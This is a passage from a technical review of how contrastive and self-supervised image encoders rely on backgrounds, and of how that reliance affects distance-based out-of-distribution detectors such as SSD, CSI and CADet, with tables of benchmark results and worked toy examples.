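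These results also depend on the simple classifier on top of each encoder, which learns from labels and can give little weight to entries of the representation that mostly encode the background. A detection score based on distances between whole representations doesn't learn to downweight those entries, so the BG-Gap could understate how much the background affects a detector that uses the same encoder.

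### What longer training changes

One might hope that an encoder learns the easy background first and the object later. Ryali and colleagues trained the three methods for 800 to 1,000 epochs and found little sign of this:

| Method | BG-Gap after shorter training | BG-Gap after longer training |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 11.1 (220 epochs) | 10.0 (800 epochs) |
| SwAV | 10.9 (100 epochs) | 11.4 (800 epochs) |
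| BYOL | 6.6 (300 epochs) | 9.1 (1,000 epochs) |

BYOL's advantage over the label-trained network disappeared, and all three gaps were now above 7.3 points. The label-trained network's figure still comes from 90 epochs of training, so longer training might have widened its gap too. Accuracy on ImageNet improved for all three methods, with BYOL's rising from 72.7% to 73.8%. Higher accuracy on ordinary photographs evidently doesn't guarantee less reliance on their backgrounds.

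Only MoCo-v2's gap shrank. Ryali and colleagues speculate that this is because it uses many negatives, some of which will have backgrounds similar to that of the view in question. This fits the earlier argument about matching negatives. But MoCo-v2 improved by only 1.1 points, and even after 800 epochs its gap was larger than BYOL's, so the negatives did not solve the problem.

### The effect of the training photographs

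Mo and colleagues trained MoCo-v2 and BYOL only on the ImageNet-9 photographs, using the smaller ResNet-18. The gaps roughly doubled, to 20.6 points for the contrastive MoCo-v2 and 21.3 for BYOL, which uses no negatives. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of about half a point, so it is hard to say which method has the larger gap. Xiao and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 with labels on the same photographs, and its gap was almost the same, at 20.2 points.

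The match is not exact, because the label-trained network was larger and the training recipes differed, but it is still evidence against blaming the contrastive loss alone. Changing the training data had a much larger effect than changing the method. For a label-trained ResNet-50, the gap was 20.2 points when trained on ImageNet-9, 14.3 when trained on about four times as many photographs of the same nine groups, and 6.0 when trained on all of ImageNet.

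It is unclear why ImageNet training helps so much. In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues varied the number of photographs and saw no noticeable change in the gap. They also thought that finer classes might make a network rely on the object, since several kinds of bird appear against the same water, but training on 144 classes instead of nine cut the gap by only 2.3 points.

The scene bias that Mo and colleagues describe includes both *background bias* and *contextual bias*, in which an encoder mixes up different objects that often appear together in a scene. For example, giraffes and zebras often appear together in safari photographs, so one crop may show a giraffe while the crop paired with it shows a zebra.

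To test whether such pairs confuse the encoder, they trained MoCo-v2 on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. They then gave a classifier one labelled example of each animal. Its error rate fluctuated but rose from 1.9% with the encoder from epoch 200 to 8.5% with the one from epoch 800. When they restricted each crop to the area around a single object, the error at epoch 800 was 1.3%, which suggests that the mixed crops caused the increase. Longer training can worsen contextual bias in MoCo-v2, even though its BG-Gap on ImageNet-9 fell slightly.

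Contrastive and label-trained networks make similar mistakes on some images. *CASTing Your Model* (2020) maps the image regions that most influenced a prediction. For a photograph of a baseball player, both a label-trained network and MoCo, the method that MoCo-v2 refines, relied on the baseball field. For a lamp, both also relied on the table below it. These few selected examples can't establish which network relies on backgrounds more often, but they show that training with labels doesn't prevent it.

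### Measurements on newer encoders

Newer encoders still rely on backgrounds. It is less certain whether contrastive training makes this worse, partly because many leading self-supervised encoders no longer use negatives. The best-known example, the DINO family, uses *self-distillation*, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network.

DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, far more than ImageNet contains. But *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that DINOv2 had a larger BG-Gap than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. More training images and a newer method evidently did not eliminate background reliance.

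DINOv3 is more robust than DINOv2 on ObjectNet, where it scores 13 points higher (*DINOv3*, 2025). ObjectNet's photographs show objects with varied backgrounds, viewpoints and orientations. Because all three change together, the gain could come from better handling of unusual viewpoints or orientations as much as from less reliance on backgrounds.

The cleanest test of negatives comes from encoders that learn from photographs and their captions. CLIP, the best-known of these, uses InfoNCE with a photograph and its caption as the positive pair, and treats the other captions in the batch as negatives. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, compared this loss with SigLIP, another contrastive loss, and with their own method, which has no negatives. All three encoders had the same architecture and learned from the same pool of about 92 million image-caption pairs. The results on ImageNet-9,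 in percent, were:

| Training | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98 | 89.41 | 77.31 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.44 | 89.41 | 78.35 | 11.1 |
| No negatives | 96.96 | 91.01 | 79.75 | 11.3 |

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that their encoder, which is trained without negatives, is less sensitive to the background because its accuracy drops less between Original and Mixed-Rand (17.2 points, against 18.7 for InfoNCE and 18.1 for SigLIP). But that drop also includes the accuracy lost from pasting itself. On the BG-Gap, which controls for pasting, their encoder falls between the two contrastive ones, and all three are within about a point of each other. Removing the negatives made the encoder more accurate on every version of the test but hardly changed its reliance on backgrounds. This result may not carry over to SimCLR or MoCo-v2, where both images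 in a positive pair are crops of the same scene.

In ImageNet-9, a background either matches the object or doesn't. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) instead measured how accuracy changes as the background becomes less related to the object, in *How Far Is Too Far?* They pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 260 backgrounds, making almost 954,000 pictures. For each background, they ranked the pasted objects by how similar their class was to that of the object originally in the scene. They measured similarity using the internal weights of ten classifiers trained on labels.

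All 35 networks tested became less accurate as the classes became less similar. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, or 14.5 on average, from the 25 most similar classes to the 25 least similar. Adjusting for the objects' size and position and for how hard each background and cut-out was reduced the average fall to 9.9 points. CLIP showed the same decline, so learning from captions did not remove it.

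The effect varied with the scene. On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy rose as the classes became less similar. These were more often settings such as rooms and roads, while natural scenes usually caused the strongest interference. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but they did not test this. The decline also depended on how they measured similarity. When they used distances in WordNet, a database of word meanings, accuracy first fell and then rose again.

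CLIP was the only contrastively trained model among the 35 in the benchmark, and the rest were ImageNet classifiers. The results therefore confirm that background reliance was still widespread in late 2026, but one contrastive model is too few to rank contrastive encoders against label-trained ones. DINOv2 served only to check the similarity scale.

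## How does a shared background mislead a detector?

A detector without labels usually scores a test image by how close its representation lies to those of the training images. The simplest score of this kind is the similarity to the nearest training image:

$$S(x) = \max_m \, \mathrm{sim}(z(x_m), z(x))$$

Here $z(x)$ is the representation of the test image and $x_m$ runs over the training images. The encoder determines which images are near each other. If much of the representation encodes the background, a boat on a pond may lie closer to the training mallards than a mallard on a city street does.

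### When the order reverses

Suppose that an encoder describes the object with a list $u$ and the background with a list $v$, each of length 1 as a vector. It joins them into the representation $(\sqrt{1-w}\,u,\ \sqrt{w}\,v)$, where $w$ is the weight of the background. The joined list also has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two images is

$$(1-w)\,(u\cdot u') + w\,(v\cdot v')$$

or $(1-w)$ times the object similarity plus $w$ times the background similarity. Let a match count 0.9 and a mismatch 0, and let every training image show a mallard on a pond. The toy duck in the last row is a partial match for the mallards, with an object similarity of 0.6.

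| Test image | Object similarity | Background similarity | Score at $w=0.2$ | Score at $w=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard on a pond (ID) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mallard on a city street (ID) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Boat on a pond (OOD) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Toy duck on a carpet (OOD) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

At $w=0.2$, a threshold of 0.6 sorts all four images correctly. At $w=0.7$, the same threshold accepts the boat, a *false acceptance* (the false positive that FPR95 counts), and rejects the mallard on the street, a *false rejection*. No threshold avoids both errors, because the boat ranks above the mallard on the street once $w$ exceeds 0.5.

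A test's images determine whether it reveals the problem. When the OOD images are all boats on ponds and half of the mallards are on streets, AUROC falls from 100% at $w=0.2$ to 50% at $w=0.7$. If every mallard is on a pond instead, AUROC is 100% at both weights, because the boats still score below the mallards' 0.90. But the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.72 to 0.27, and with real photographs, whose scores vary, a smaller gap means more mistakes.

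Background reliance can also help. The toy duck looks somewhat like a mallard, but its background is new. Raising $w$ from 0.2 to 0.7 widens the gap between the toy duck and the mallard on a pond from 0.42 to 0.72. A detector that relies on backgrounds will therefore do well on a test where the familiar images have their usual backgrounds and the OOD images have new ones.

So the best weight depends on the OOD images, which the detector's designer has not seen. Li and colleagues list this among the basic failures of distance-based detection, because a method with access only to ID data has to choose its distance measure by a rule of thumb.

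### Mahalanobis distance

Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about how the training representations are distributed. Another family first fits a simple distribution to them, then measures how far a test image lies from it. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR's loss and used the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

where $z$ is the encoder's output for the test image, scaled to length 1, $\mu$ is the average over the training images, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. A high value means OOD. The method allows for several clusters of training images, each with its own $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but a single cluster worked best with the encoder's last layer.

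Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides the difference along each main direction of variation by the variance in that direction. Sehwag and colleagues justified this by testing the directions one at a time, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, as OOD. The directions with the most variance, which dominate an ordinary distance, were the least useful for telling the two datasets apart.

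If the encoder spends its high-variance directions on a wide range of backgrounds, this rescaling should reduce their influence. But it can also make an unusual background count for more. Take an encoder with just two entries: one is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, the other +1 for water and −1 for land. A boat gets 0 for the bird. If half of the training birds are waterbirds and 95% of all the birds appear on their usual background, each entry has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The distances are:

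| Test image | Entries | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 1.05 |
| Boat on water | (0, 1) | 5.3 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | 20 |

This encoder records the bird and the background equally clearly, but the familiar bird's distance is almost four times the boat's because the bird's combination of entries was rare in training. A real representation has thousands of entries, and a boat would probably change some that hardly vary among birds, which would raise the boat's distance.

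SSD was a large advance on most earlier label-free detectors. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as OOD, an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input) had an AUROC of 2.5%, meaning it nearly always rated the house numbers as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 photographs. SSD reached 99.6% on the same test, and 90.6% when CIFAR-100 was the OOD data. A label-trained network with the same training budget and the same kind of score matched both results. But SSD did much worse than the label-trained network on ImageNet-O, the set of images chosen because they fooled a label-trained network. SSD scored 45.2%, which is below chance, and the label-trained network scored 75.5%.

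### CSI: rotated copies as negatives

CSI ("contrasting shifted instances"), the detector of Tack and colleagues, changes both the training and the score. The shifted instances are rotated copies of the training photographs, and each photograph enters the batch at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The program then makes two views of each copy with the usual crops and colour changes, and applies SimCLR's loss to the enlarged batch. Two views of the upright mallard are a positive pair, while an upright view and a sideways view of the same mallard are a negative pair.

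The rotated copies serve as OOD images. A sideways mallard is unlike the training photographs but has the same colours and textures, so separating it from the upright one trains the encoder on images just outside the familiar distribution. To choose the transformation, Tack and colleagues measured how well an ordinary SimCLR encoder distinguished transformed images from originals, a measure they call *OOD-ness*. They then tried each transformation in both roles. The baseline without any of them had an AUROC of 87.9%.

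| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC, copies as positives | AUROC, copies as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled patches | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |

Using rotated copies as positives lowered the detection score by 11.4 points, while using them as negatives raised it by 6.4. Training the encoder to ignore rotation apparently removes information needed for detection. The best transformation depends on the data. On a dataset of textures, many of which look the same when rotated, rotation made detection worse and noise improved it.

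In a second training task, a small classifier predicts which of the four rotations an image has undergone. Contrasting the rotated copies without this classifier gave 91.6%, and the classifier without the contrastive loss gave 88.6%. Using both gave the 94.3% in the table.

The basic score multiplies the nearest-neighbour similarity by the length of the representation:

$$s_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m \, \mathrm{sim}(z(x_m), z(x)) \cdot \|z(x)\|$$

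The loss compares only directions, so it is surprising that length helps. Tack and colleagues found that the lengths for ID images grew larger than those for OOD images during training. They suspect that increasing the length is an easy way to raise the similarity of a positive pair. If the outputs for two views are one unit apart, their cosine similarity is 0.5 when each has length 1 and 0.98 when each has length 5.

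The full CSI score adds up the evidence from all four rotations:

$$s_{\text{CSI}}(x) = \sum_r \left[\lambda_r\, s_{\text{con}}(r(x)) + \lambda'_r\, c_r(r(x))\right]$$

where:

- $r$ runs over the four rotations, and $s_{\text{con}}(r(x))$ compares the rotated test image with training images rotated by the same angle;
- $c_r$ is the rotation classifier's output for the correct angle, before conversion to a probability;
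- $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda'_r$ scale the terms so that each averages 1 over the training images.

The program averages this score over 40 random views of the test image. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, similarity alone had an AUROC of 90.1%, length alone 92.7% and their product 93.3%. On 30 classes of ImageNet, the figures were 83.2%, 88.6% and 89.3%. Length contributed more than similarity on both datasets.

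In a *one-class* test, one class is familiar and all the others are OOD, and the result is averaged over tests in which each class takes a turn as the familiar one. CSI raised the best AUROC in these tests from 90.1% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.7% to 91.6% on the 30 ImageNet classes. When all 30 classes were familiar at once, still without labels, it reached 97.1% against images of dogs, 94.7% against flowers and 90.5% against birds. Its worst result was 78.3%, against Places-365, a collection of scenes such as rooms and landscapes.

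A photograph of a scene is almost all background, so CSI's low result on Places-365 is what we would expect if it relied on backgrounds. The version of CSI trained with labels reached 92.5% on the same test, but it also used a different detection score, the classifier's confidence. Nobody checked how many of the scenes resembled backgrounds in the 30 classes.

The one-class results on CIFAR-10 are just as ambiguous. A detector trained only on deer had an AUROC of 69.0% against horses, and one trained only on airplanes had 79.6% against ships. Deer and horse images may share grassy backgrounds, and airplane and ship images may share blue ones. But the detector trained on horses had 94.2% against deer, and the one trained on ships had 96.6% against airplanes. A shared background should make detection somewhat harder in both directions, so it can't easily explain the whole difference.

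CSI's training doesn't specifically discourage background reliance. Rotating a photograph turns the pond along with the mallard, so the encoder can often predict the angle from the horizon or the sky. At $w=0.7$ in the earlier example, the mallard on the street would need a representation more than 2.3 times as long as the boat's to rank above it.

### Do the usual test pairs share backgrounds?

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) images in the usual benchmark probably don't share a background with the familiar data, at least not in a way that would mislead a detector. The benchmark uses CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and other collections as OOD. According to *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), these include textures, scenes, other objects and SVHN, a set of 26,032 test images of street numbers. CIFAR-10 photographs centre on an animal or a vehicle, while SVHN images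 are close-ups of digits on a wall or a sign. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes the two as substantially different in appearance.

A very simple score can exploit that difference. Tack and colleagues measured how much neighbouring pixels differ in each image, and scored test images by how far this amount was from the training average. It involves no neural network:

| OOD images, with CIFAR-10 familiar | AUROC of CSI | AUROC of the pixel score |
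|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 99.8 | 85.9 |
| LSUN scenes, as first released | 97.5 | 95.7 |
| ImageNet objects, as first released | 97.6 | 90.5 |
| LSUN scenes, resized correctly | 90.3 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet objects, resized correctly | 93.3 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.2 | 52.1 |

A faulty resizing step left noise in the first releases of the LSUN and ImageNet sets, which made them easy to detect as OOD. Once Tack and colleagues resized the images correctly, the pixel score was no better than guessing, and CSI's AUROC fell too. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) reported a similar result for a simple model of pixel colours, which rivalled published detectors on most of the usual dataset pairs but failed badly when the OOD images were a held-out class of CIFAR-10.

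An AUROC of 99.8% on SVHN therefore doesn't show that a detector could reject a boat on a familiar pond. SVHN images are more like the toy duck on the carpet, because their backgrounds are unfamiliar too, so background reliance may even improve the result.

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows an exception, a house-number image that lay unusually close to the CIFAR-100 photographs, and suggests that its deep blue background and low resolution made it look like a cloud. This is one selected image from a test with a different kind of network.

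CIFAR-100 is more likely to share backgrounds with CIFAR-10, since both consist of photographs of objects, many of them on grass or against the sky. But the objects are also more alike, so we can't tell from the lower AUROC how much each kind of similarity contributes. Researchers call such a pair *near-OOD* and a pair like CIFAR-10 and SVHN *far-OOD*. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance-based scores do well on far-OOD images but worse on near-OOD ones. It attributes this partly to some atypical training images that lie closer to near-OOD images than to other ID images. At $w=0.7$, a training photograph of a mallard on a street would be such an image, because its similarity is 0.63 to a boat on a similar street and only 0.27 to a mallard on a pond. The paper doesn't attribute the problem to backgrounds, though.

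### Contrastive training with and without labels

If a model trained without labels uses much of its representation to encode things other than the object, labels should help most when the OOD images share those things with the training data. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2022) compares three ways of training a ResNet-50: MoCo, which is contrastive and uses no labels; SupCLR, the contrastive variant that treats all images of one class as positives; and an ordinary classifier trained with labels.

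They scored each encoder in two ways. The Mahalanobis score used the class labels, with a separate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for each class. Kernel density estimation, which estimates how densely the training representations surround a test image, used no labels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, AUROC in percent was:

| OOD images | Score | MoCo | SupCLR | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Density, no labels | 57.4 | 96.2 | 95.0 |
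| SVHN | Mahalanobis, with labels | 90.8 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Density, no labels | 57.6 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis, with labels | 78.4 | 90.2 | 87.5 |

With the Mahalanobis score, MoCo did slightly better than the classifier on the far-OOD pair but 9 points worse on the near-OOD pair. With the density score, MoCo came last on every pair tested. The paper concludes that label-free contrastive training suits far-OOD detection but is ineffective for near-OOD detection.

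To explain this, they measured how much the representations of each class differed from those of the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10 the total difference was 44 for MoCo and 194 for SupCLR. They think MoCo's figure is low because its representation mostly holds information common to all the classes. Near-OOD images are likely to share that information, while far-OOD images differ in it. They also found that MoCo's representations varied in more directions than those of the other two. Without labels to identify which directions matter, this variation gives an OOD image more ways to resemble the training data.

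Backgrounds fit this description well, but Keshtmand and colleagues didn't test them, and texture or lighting could produce the same pattern. MoCo's results near 57% don't apply to label-free scores in general, because SSD and CSI reached over 99% on SVHN without labels. Keshtmand and colleagues also trained with a temperature of 0.07, whereas SSD and CSI used 0.5. When Sehwag and colleagues lowered SSD's temperature from 0.5 to 0.1, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 89.5% to 85.5%. At 0.01, it fell to 71.6%.

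### A theorem about confident mistakes

Ming and colleagues prove that a classifier can be as confident as you like about a spurious OOD image. The theorem concerns a linear classifier with two classes, say waterbirds ($y=1$) and landbirds ($y=-1$), where $\eta$ is the proportion of waterbirds. Each image has core features $z_c$ and spurious features $z_s$, which follow normal distributions:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

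The subscript $e$ stands for an *environment*, a part of the training data with its own typical backgrounds, such as the photographs from one region. The core features follow the same distributions in all environments, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ may differ between them. The proof has four steps.

1. **Find the best weight for one feature.** If a number $t$ averages $m$ for waterbirds and $-m$ for landbirds, with variance $v$ in both classes, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of a waterbird as $2mt/v + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. The best weight for $t$ is therefore $2m/v$.

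2. **Find a shortcut that works everywhere.** Look for a direction $p$ of length 1 in the spurious features such that $p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ has the same positive value $\beta$ in every environment. Up to the scaling of $p$, this sets one linear equation per environment. It has a solution if there are at least as many spurious features as environments and the averages $\mu_e$ are linearly independent. The best weight for the number $p^\top z_s$ is then $2\beta$ in every environment.

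3. **Remove the core features.** A classifier that uses $z_c$ and $p^\top z_s$ has the log-odds
$$\frac{2\mu_c^\top z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + 2\beta\,p^\top z_s + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$
Now replace the bird with an object whose features $z_{\text{out}}$ are at right angles to $\mu_c$, so that they favour neither kind of bird. The first term becomes zero, and only the background and the proportion of waterbirds affect the prediction.

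4. **Choose the confidence.** For any confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, the classifier gives the image a probability $c$ of being a waterbird if
$$p^\top z_s = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)}$$
The right-hand side is always a finite number, so a background with this value exists in the model.

Ordinary backgrounds can produce high probabilities. With equal numbers of both birds, $\beta=1$ and $\sigma_e=1$, $p^\top z_s$ has a mean and standard deviation of 1 for waterbirds. A boat on an average waterbird background gets a waterbird probability of 88%. A probability of 99% requires a value of 2.3, which about one in ten waterbird photographs exceeds.

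Some training methods try to exclude spurious features by requiring the same classifier to be best in every environment. By step 2, the shortcut $p^\top z_s$ meets that requirement, so these methods may not remove it. Citing earlier work, Ming and colleagues add that the background alone can predict better than the core features alone. With equal numbers of both birds, this happens when the shortcut's signal-to-noise ratio, $\beta\sigma_e$, exceeds that of the core features, $\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$.

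The theorem proves that such OOD images exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes that the classifier uses the background. A classifier that used only the core features would give each bird a probability of 50% for the boat image, which is the right answer for an image that shows neither bird. In the paper's experiments with label-trained networks, spurious OOD images were harder to detect than non-spurious ones.

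### What carries over to scores without labels

A label-free detector has no probability of "waterbird", so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. A classifier's confidence can grow without limit as the background value becomes more extreme, but the Mahalanobis distance grows too. In the numerical example, a background value of 10 would lead the classifier to assign "waterbird" a probability above 99.9999%. But that value is nine standard deviations above the waterbird average, so the distance would also be very large, and the detector would flag the image. A background can cause a distance-based score to miss an out-of-distribution image only if that background is typical of the training data.

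CSI's score is more like the classifier in this respect, because it rises with the length of the representation and has no upper limit. Whether familiar backgrounds make image representations longer is unknown. *SpurAudio* (2026) found that in sound recordings, background cues mostly affected the length of the representation, while the sound to be recognised mostly affected its direction. That study looked at classification from a few examples, so it is only a reason to test CSI for the same effect.

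Distance-based scores also have an advantage over the classifier in the theorem. The classifier ignores $z_{\text{out}}$ because it weights only the features that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. A distance uses every entry of the representation, including those where a boat differs from both kinds of bird. This helps only if the encoder records such features, which contrastive training doesn't guarantee.

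Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that a detector can fail when the training task doesn't depend on the part of the image that determines the label. Suppose that an image consists of two independent parts, and that the training task depends only on the first and the label only on the second. A representation that keeps only what the task needs then contains no information about the second part. This is true even if the training images are chosen by label, because the two parts are independent. No score computed from the representation can then separate familiar labels from new ones, a failure they call *label blindness*.

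If the first part is the scene and the second part is the object, this is the earlier background-only encoder with $w=1$, and the boat on the pond would score exactly as high as the mallard. The assumptions are strict, though. Birds and water are not independent in ordinary photographs, and a real encoder may keep more information than its training task needs. Yang and colleagues argue that detection is still unreliable when the representation contains almost no information about the label, rather than none.

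They tested this by holding out a quarter of the classes in a dataset and using them as the OOD images, so that familiar and unfamiliar images had nearly everything in common except the label. They compared two label-free scores on a SimCLR encoder with the confidence of a label-trained classifier. AUROC in percent was:

| Dataset | SimCLR, nearest neighbours | SimCLR, Mahalanobis | Label-trained classifier |
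|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 52.0 | 55.0 | 70.8 |
| Car models | 52.5 | 52.7 | 69.2 |
| Dishes of food | 61.1 | 64.4 | 78.8 |

Both SimCLR scores performed close to chance on faces and cars. SimCLR did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, split in the same way, perhaps because their classes look less alike. Yang and colleagues conclude that the usual test pairs hide this weakness because their familiar and unfamiliar images differ in many other ways. The images in these tests had mostly the face or the general shape of a car in common, so the results support the general mechanism but don't measure the effect of backgrounds.

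## Why did a contrastive detector trained on ImageNet struggle with plant photographs?

With ImageNet as the familiar data, the contrastive detector CADet had an AUROC of 83.4% on the iNaturalist test set, which shows plant species absent from ImageNet. The same score reached 95.3% with a label-trained encoder of the same architecture. In their CADet paper, Guille-Escuret and colleagues suggested that the plant photographs have backgrounds similar to those in ImageNet, and that contrastive encoders are especially prone to rely on backgrounds. They did not test this, and other explanations fit at least some of the results.

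### How CADet scores an image

CADet targets two kinds of unusual image: photographs of new classes, and *adversarial examples*, which are familiar photographs with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. Its encoder is a ResNet-50 that learned from ImageNet for 800 epochs with SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR. Scoring a test image takes five steps:

1. The program makes 50 random views of the image. Each is a crop at a fixed scale of 75%, and some are mirrored. The colour changes, blur and greyscale from training play no part here.
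2. It averages the cosine similarity of the encoder's outputs over all pairs of these views. The result is the *in-similarity*, $m^{\text{in}}$. Training taught the encoder to represent views of one ImageNet photograph alike, and this may work less well on an unusual image.
3. It compares the 50 views with 50 views of each of 300 held-out ImageNet photographs. The average of these 750,000 similarities is the *out-similarity*, $m^{\text{out}}$.
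4. It adds the two, after multiplying the out-similarity by a constant $\gamma$:
$$S = m^{\text{in}} + \gamma\, m^{\text{out}}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m^{\text{in}})}{\mathrm{Var}(m^{\text{out}})}}$$
5. It compares $S$ with the scores of 2,000 other ImageNet photographs. If fewer than about 5% of them score lower, for example, the detector can flag the image, at the cost of wrongly flagging about 5% of familiar images.

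The variances for $\gamma$ come from the same 2,000 photographs. On ImageNet, the out-similarity has a standard deviation of about 0.041 and the in-similarity only 0.009, so $\gamma$ is about 0.22. Without this calibration, the out-similarity would dominate the sum. The calibration uses only familiar images, so nobody has to guess what the OOD images will look like.

Both parts are useful because, as Guille-Escuret and colleagues found, the out-similarity better separated new classes from ImageNet, while the in-similarity better separated adversarial examples. CADet was much stronger on adversarial examples, where its AUROC averaged 96.1% over three kinds of attack, compared with 76.6% when the same score was computed with the label-trained encoder.

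### Is the encoder or the score to blame?

The contrastive encoder did about as well on the plants as on ImageNet-O, the set of images that had fooled a ResNet-50, so the plants were not unusually hard for it. The label-trained encoder did much better on the plants than on ImageNet-O. It outperformed the contrastive encoder on the plants but did worse than it on ImageNet-O.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tried nine other detection scores on both encoders. Most of these scores need a classifier, so the researchers trained a simple one on top of the contrastive encoder, using all of ImageNet's labels. The table shows four of the nine scores and the average of all nine, as AUROC in percent. *Residual* measures how much of a representation lies outside the main directions in which the training representations vary, and *ViM* combines it with the classifier's output.

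| Score | Plants, label-trained | Plants, contrastive | ImageNet-O, label-trained | ImageNet-O, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADet | 95.28 | 83.42 | 70.73 | 82.29 |
| Classifier's confidence | 88.58 | 76.93 | 56.13 | 54.09 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.48 | 72.60 | 80.15 | 76.49 |
| Residual | 84.63 | 78.60 | 81.15 | 80.99 |
| ViM | 89.26 | 72.17 | 81.02 | 85.11 |
| Average of the nine other scores | 87.0 | 76.2 | 66.1 | 66.1 |

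On the plants, the contrastive encoder did worse with all ten scores, by 11.9 points with CADet and by an average of 10.8 points with the others. The weakness therefore lies mostly in the encoder, not in how CADet combines similarities. With the contrastive encoder, CADet performed better on plants than any other score did.

On ImageNet-O, the contrastive encoder was 11.6 points ahead with CADet, but the two encoders tied on average across the other nine scores. This lead seems to depend on combining CADet with a contrastive encoder, so it is weak evidence that contrastive encoders are generally better at detecting such images.

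The contrastive encoder does capture a difference between the plant photographs and ImageNet. In a separate experiment, Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested small groups of images by comparing the similarities within a group with those between the group and ImageNet. With groups of five plant photographs, the encoder reached an AUROC of 99.2%. They attribute this to the plant photographs being unusually similar to one another. The images might resemble each other because they all show plants or because they all show greenery, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

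### The background conjecture

Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that spurious backgrounds are a bigger problem for contrastive encoders than for label-trained networks, because the background helps so much in matching views. They conjecture that similar backgrounds in ImageNet and the plant photographs hide the differences in the features that matter.

The only figures in the paper that bear on this directly are the average similarities for the contrastive encoder, shown here with their standard deviations:

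| Test images | In-similarity | Out-similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.972 (0.009) | 0.321 (0.041) |
| iNaturalist plants | 0.967 (0.009) | 0.296 (0.026) |
| ImageNet-O | 0.969 (0.010) | 0.275 (0.048) |

The plant photographs resemble ImageNet photographs more than the ImageNet-O images do, as the conjecture predicts. A modest background effect would be enough to produce this difference. If greenery raised a plant photograph's similarity to one in ten ImageNet photographs by 0.2, its average similarity would rise by 0.02, about the difference between the plants and ImageNet-O.

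But any feature that the plants share with some ImageNet images, such as colour, lighting, framing or flower shape, could produce the same figures. An average over whole representations doesn't show which feature is responsible. The paper also gives no such figures for the label-trained encoder. If the plants were relatively close to ImageNet in that encoder's representations too, their closeness would not explain why the contrastive encoder did worse.

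What counts as the background is also somewhat ambiguous. Leaves and grass surround many of the animals in ImageNet, but in a plant photograph the leaves may be the subject. An encoder that learned to represent greenery because it helps match two crops of a bird photograph might give a fern features similar to those of its training images, even if nothing is visible behind the fern. The fern would still count as spurious OOD, but not as a new object in front of a familiar scene.

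### A citation that does not support the remedy

The CADet paper proposes altering backgrounds during training as a remedy, and states that Ma et al. (2018) did this successfully. However, the paper listed in its references is *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* by Ma, Li and colleagues, which is about detecting adversarial examples and has nothing to do with backgrounds.

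Ma and colleagues measured how quickly the number of neighbours around an image's representation grows with distance. Fast growth suggests that the image lies in a region with many dimensions, and they expected adversarial examples to lie in such regions because an attack can change every pixel. They computed this measure at each layer of a network trained with labels, then trained a small classifier on the results to separate adversarial images from normal and noisy ones. The classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 98.9% against the strongest attack they tried. The other two datasets contained handwritten digits and house numbers. They altered the images only with attacks and random noise, and did not change backgrounds in any experiment.

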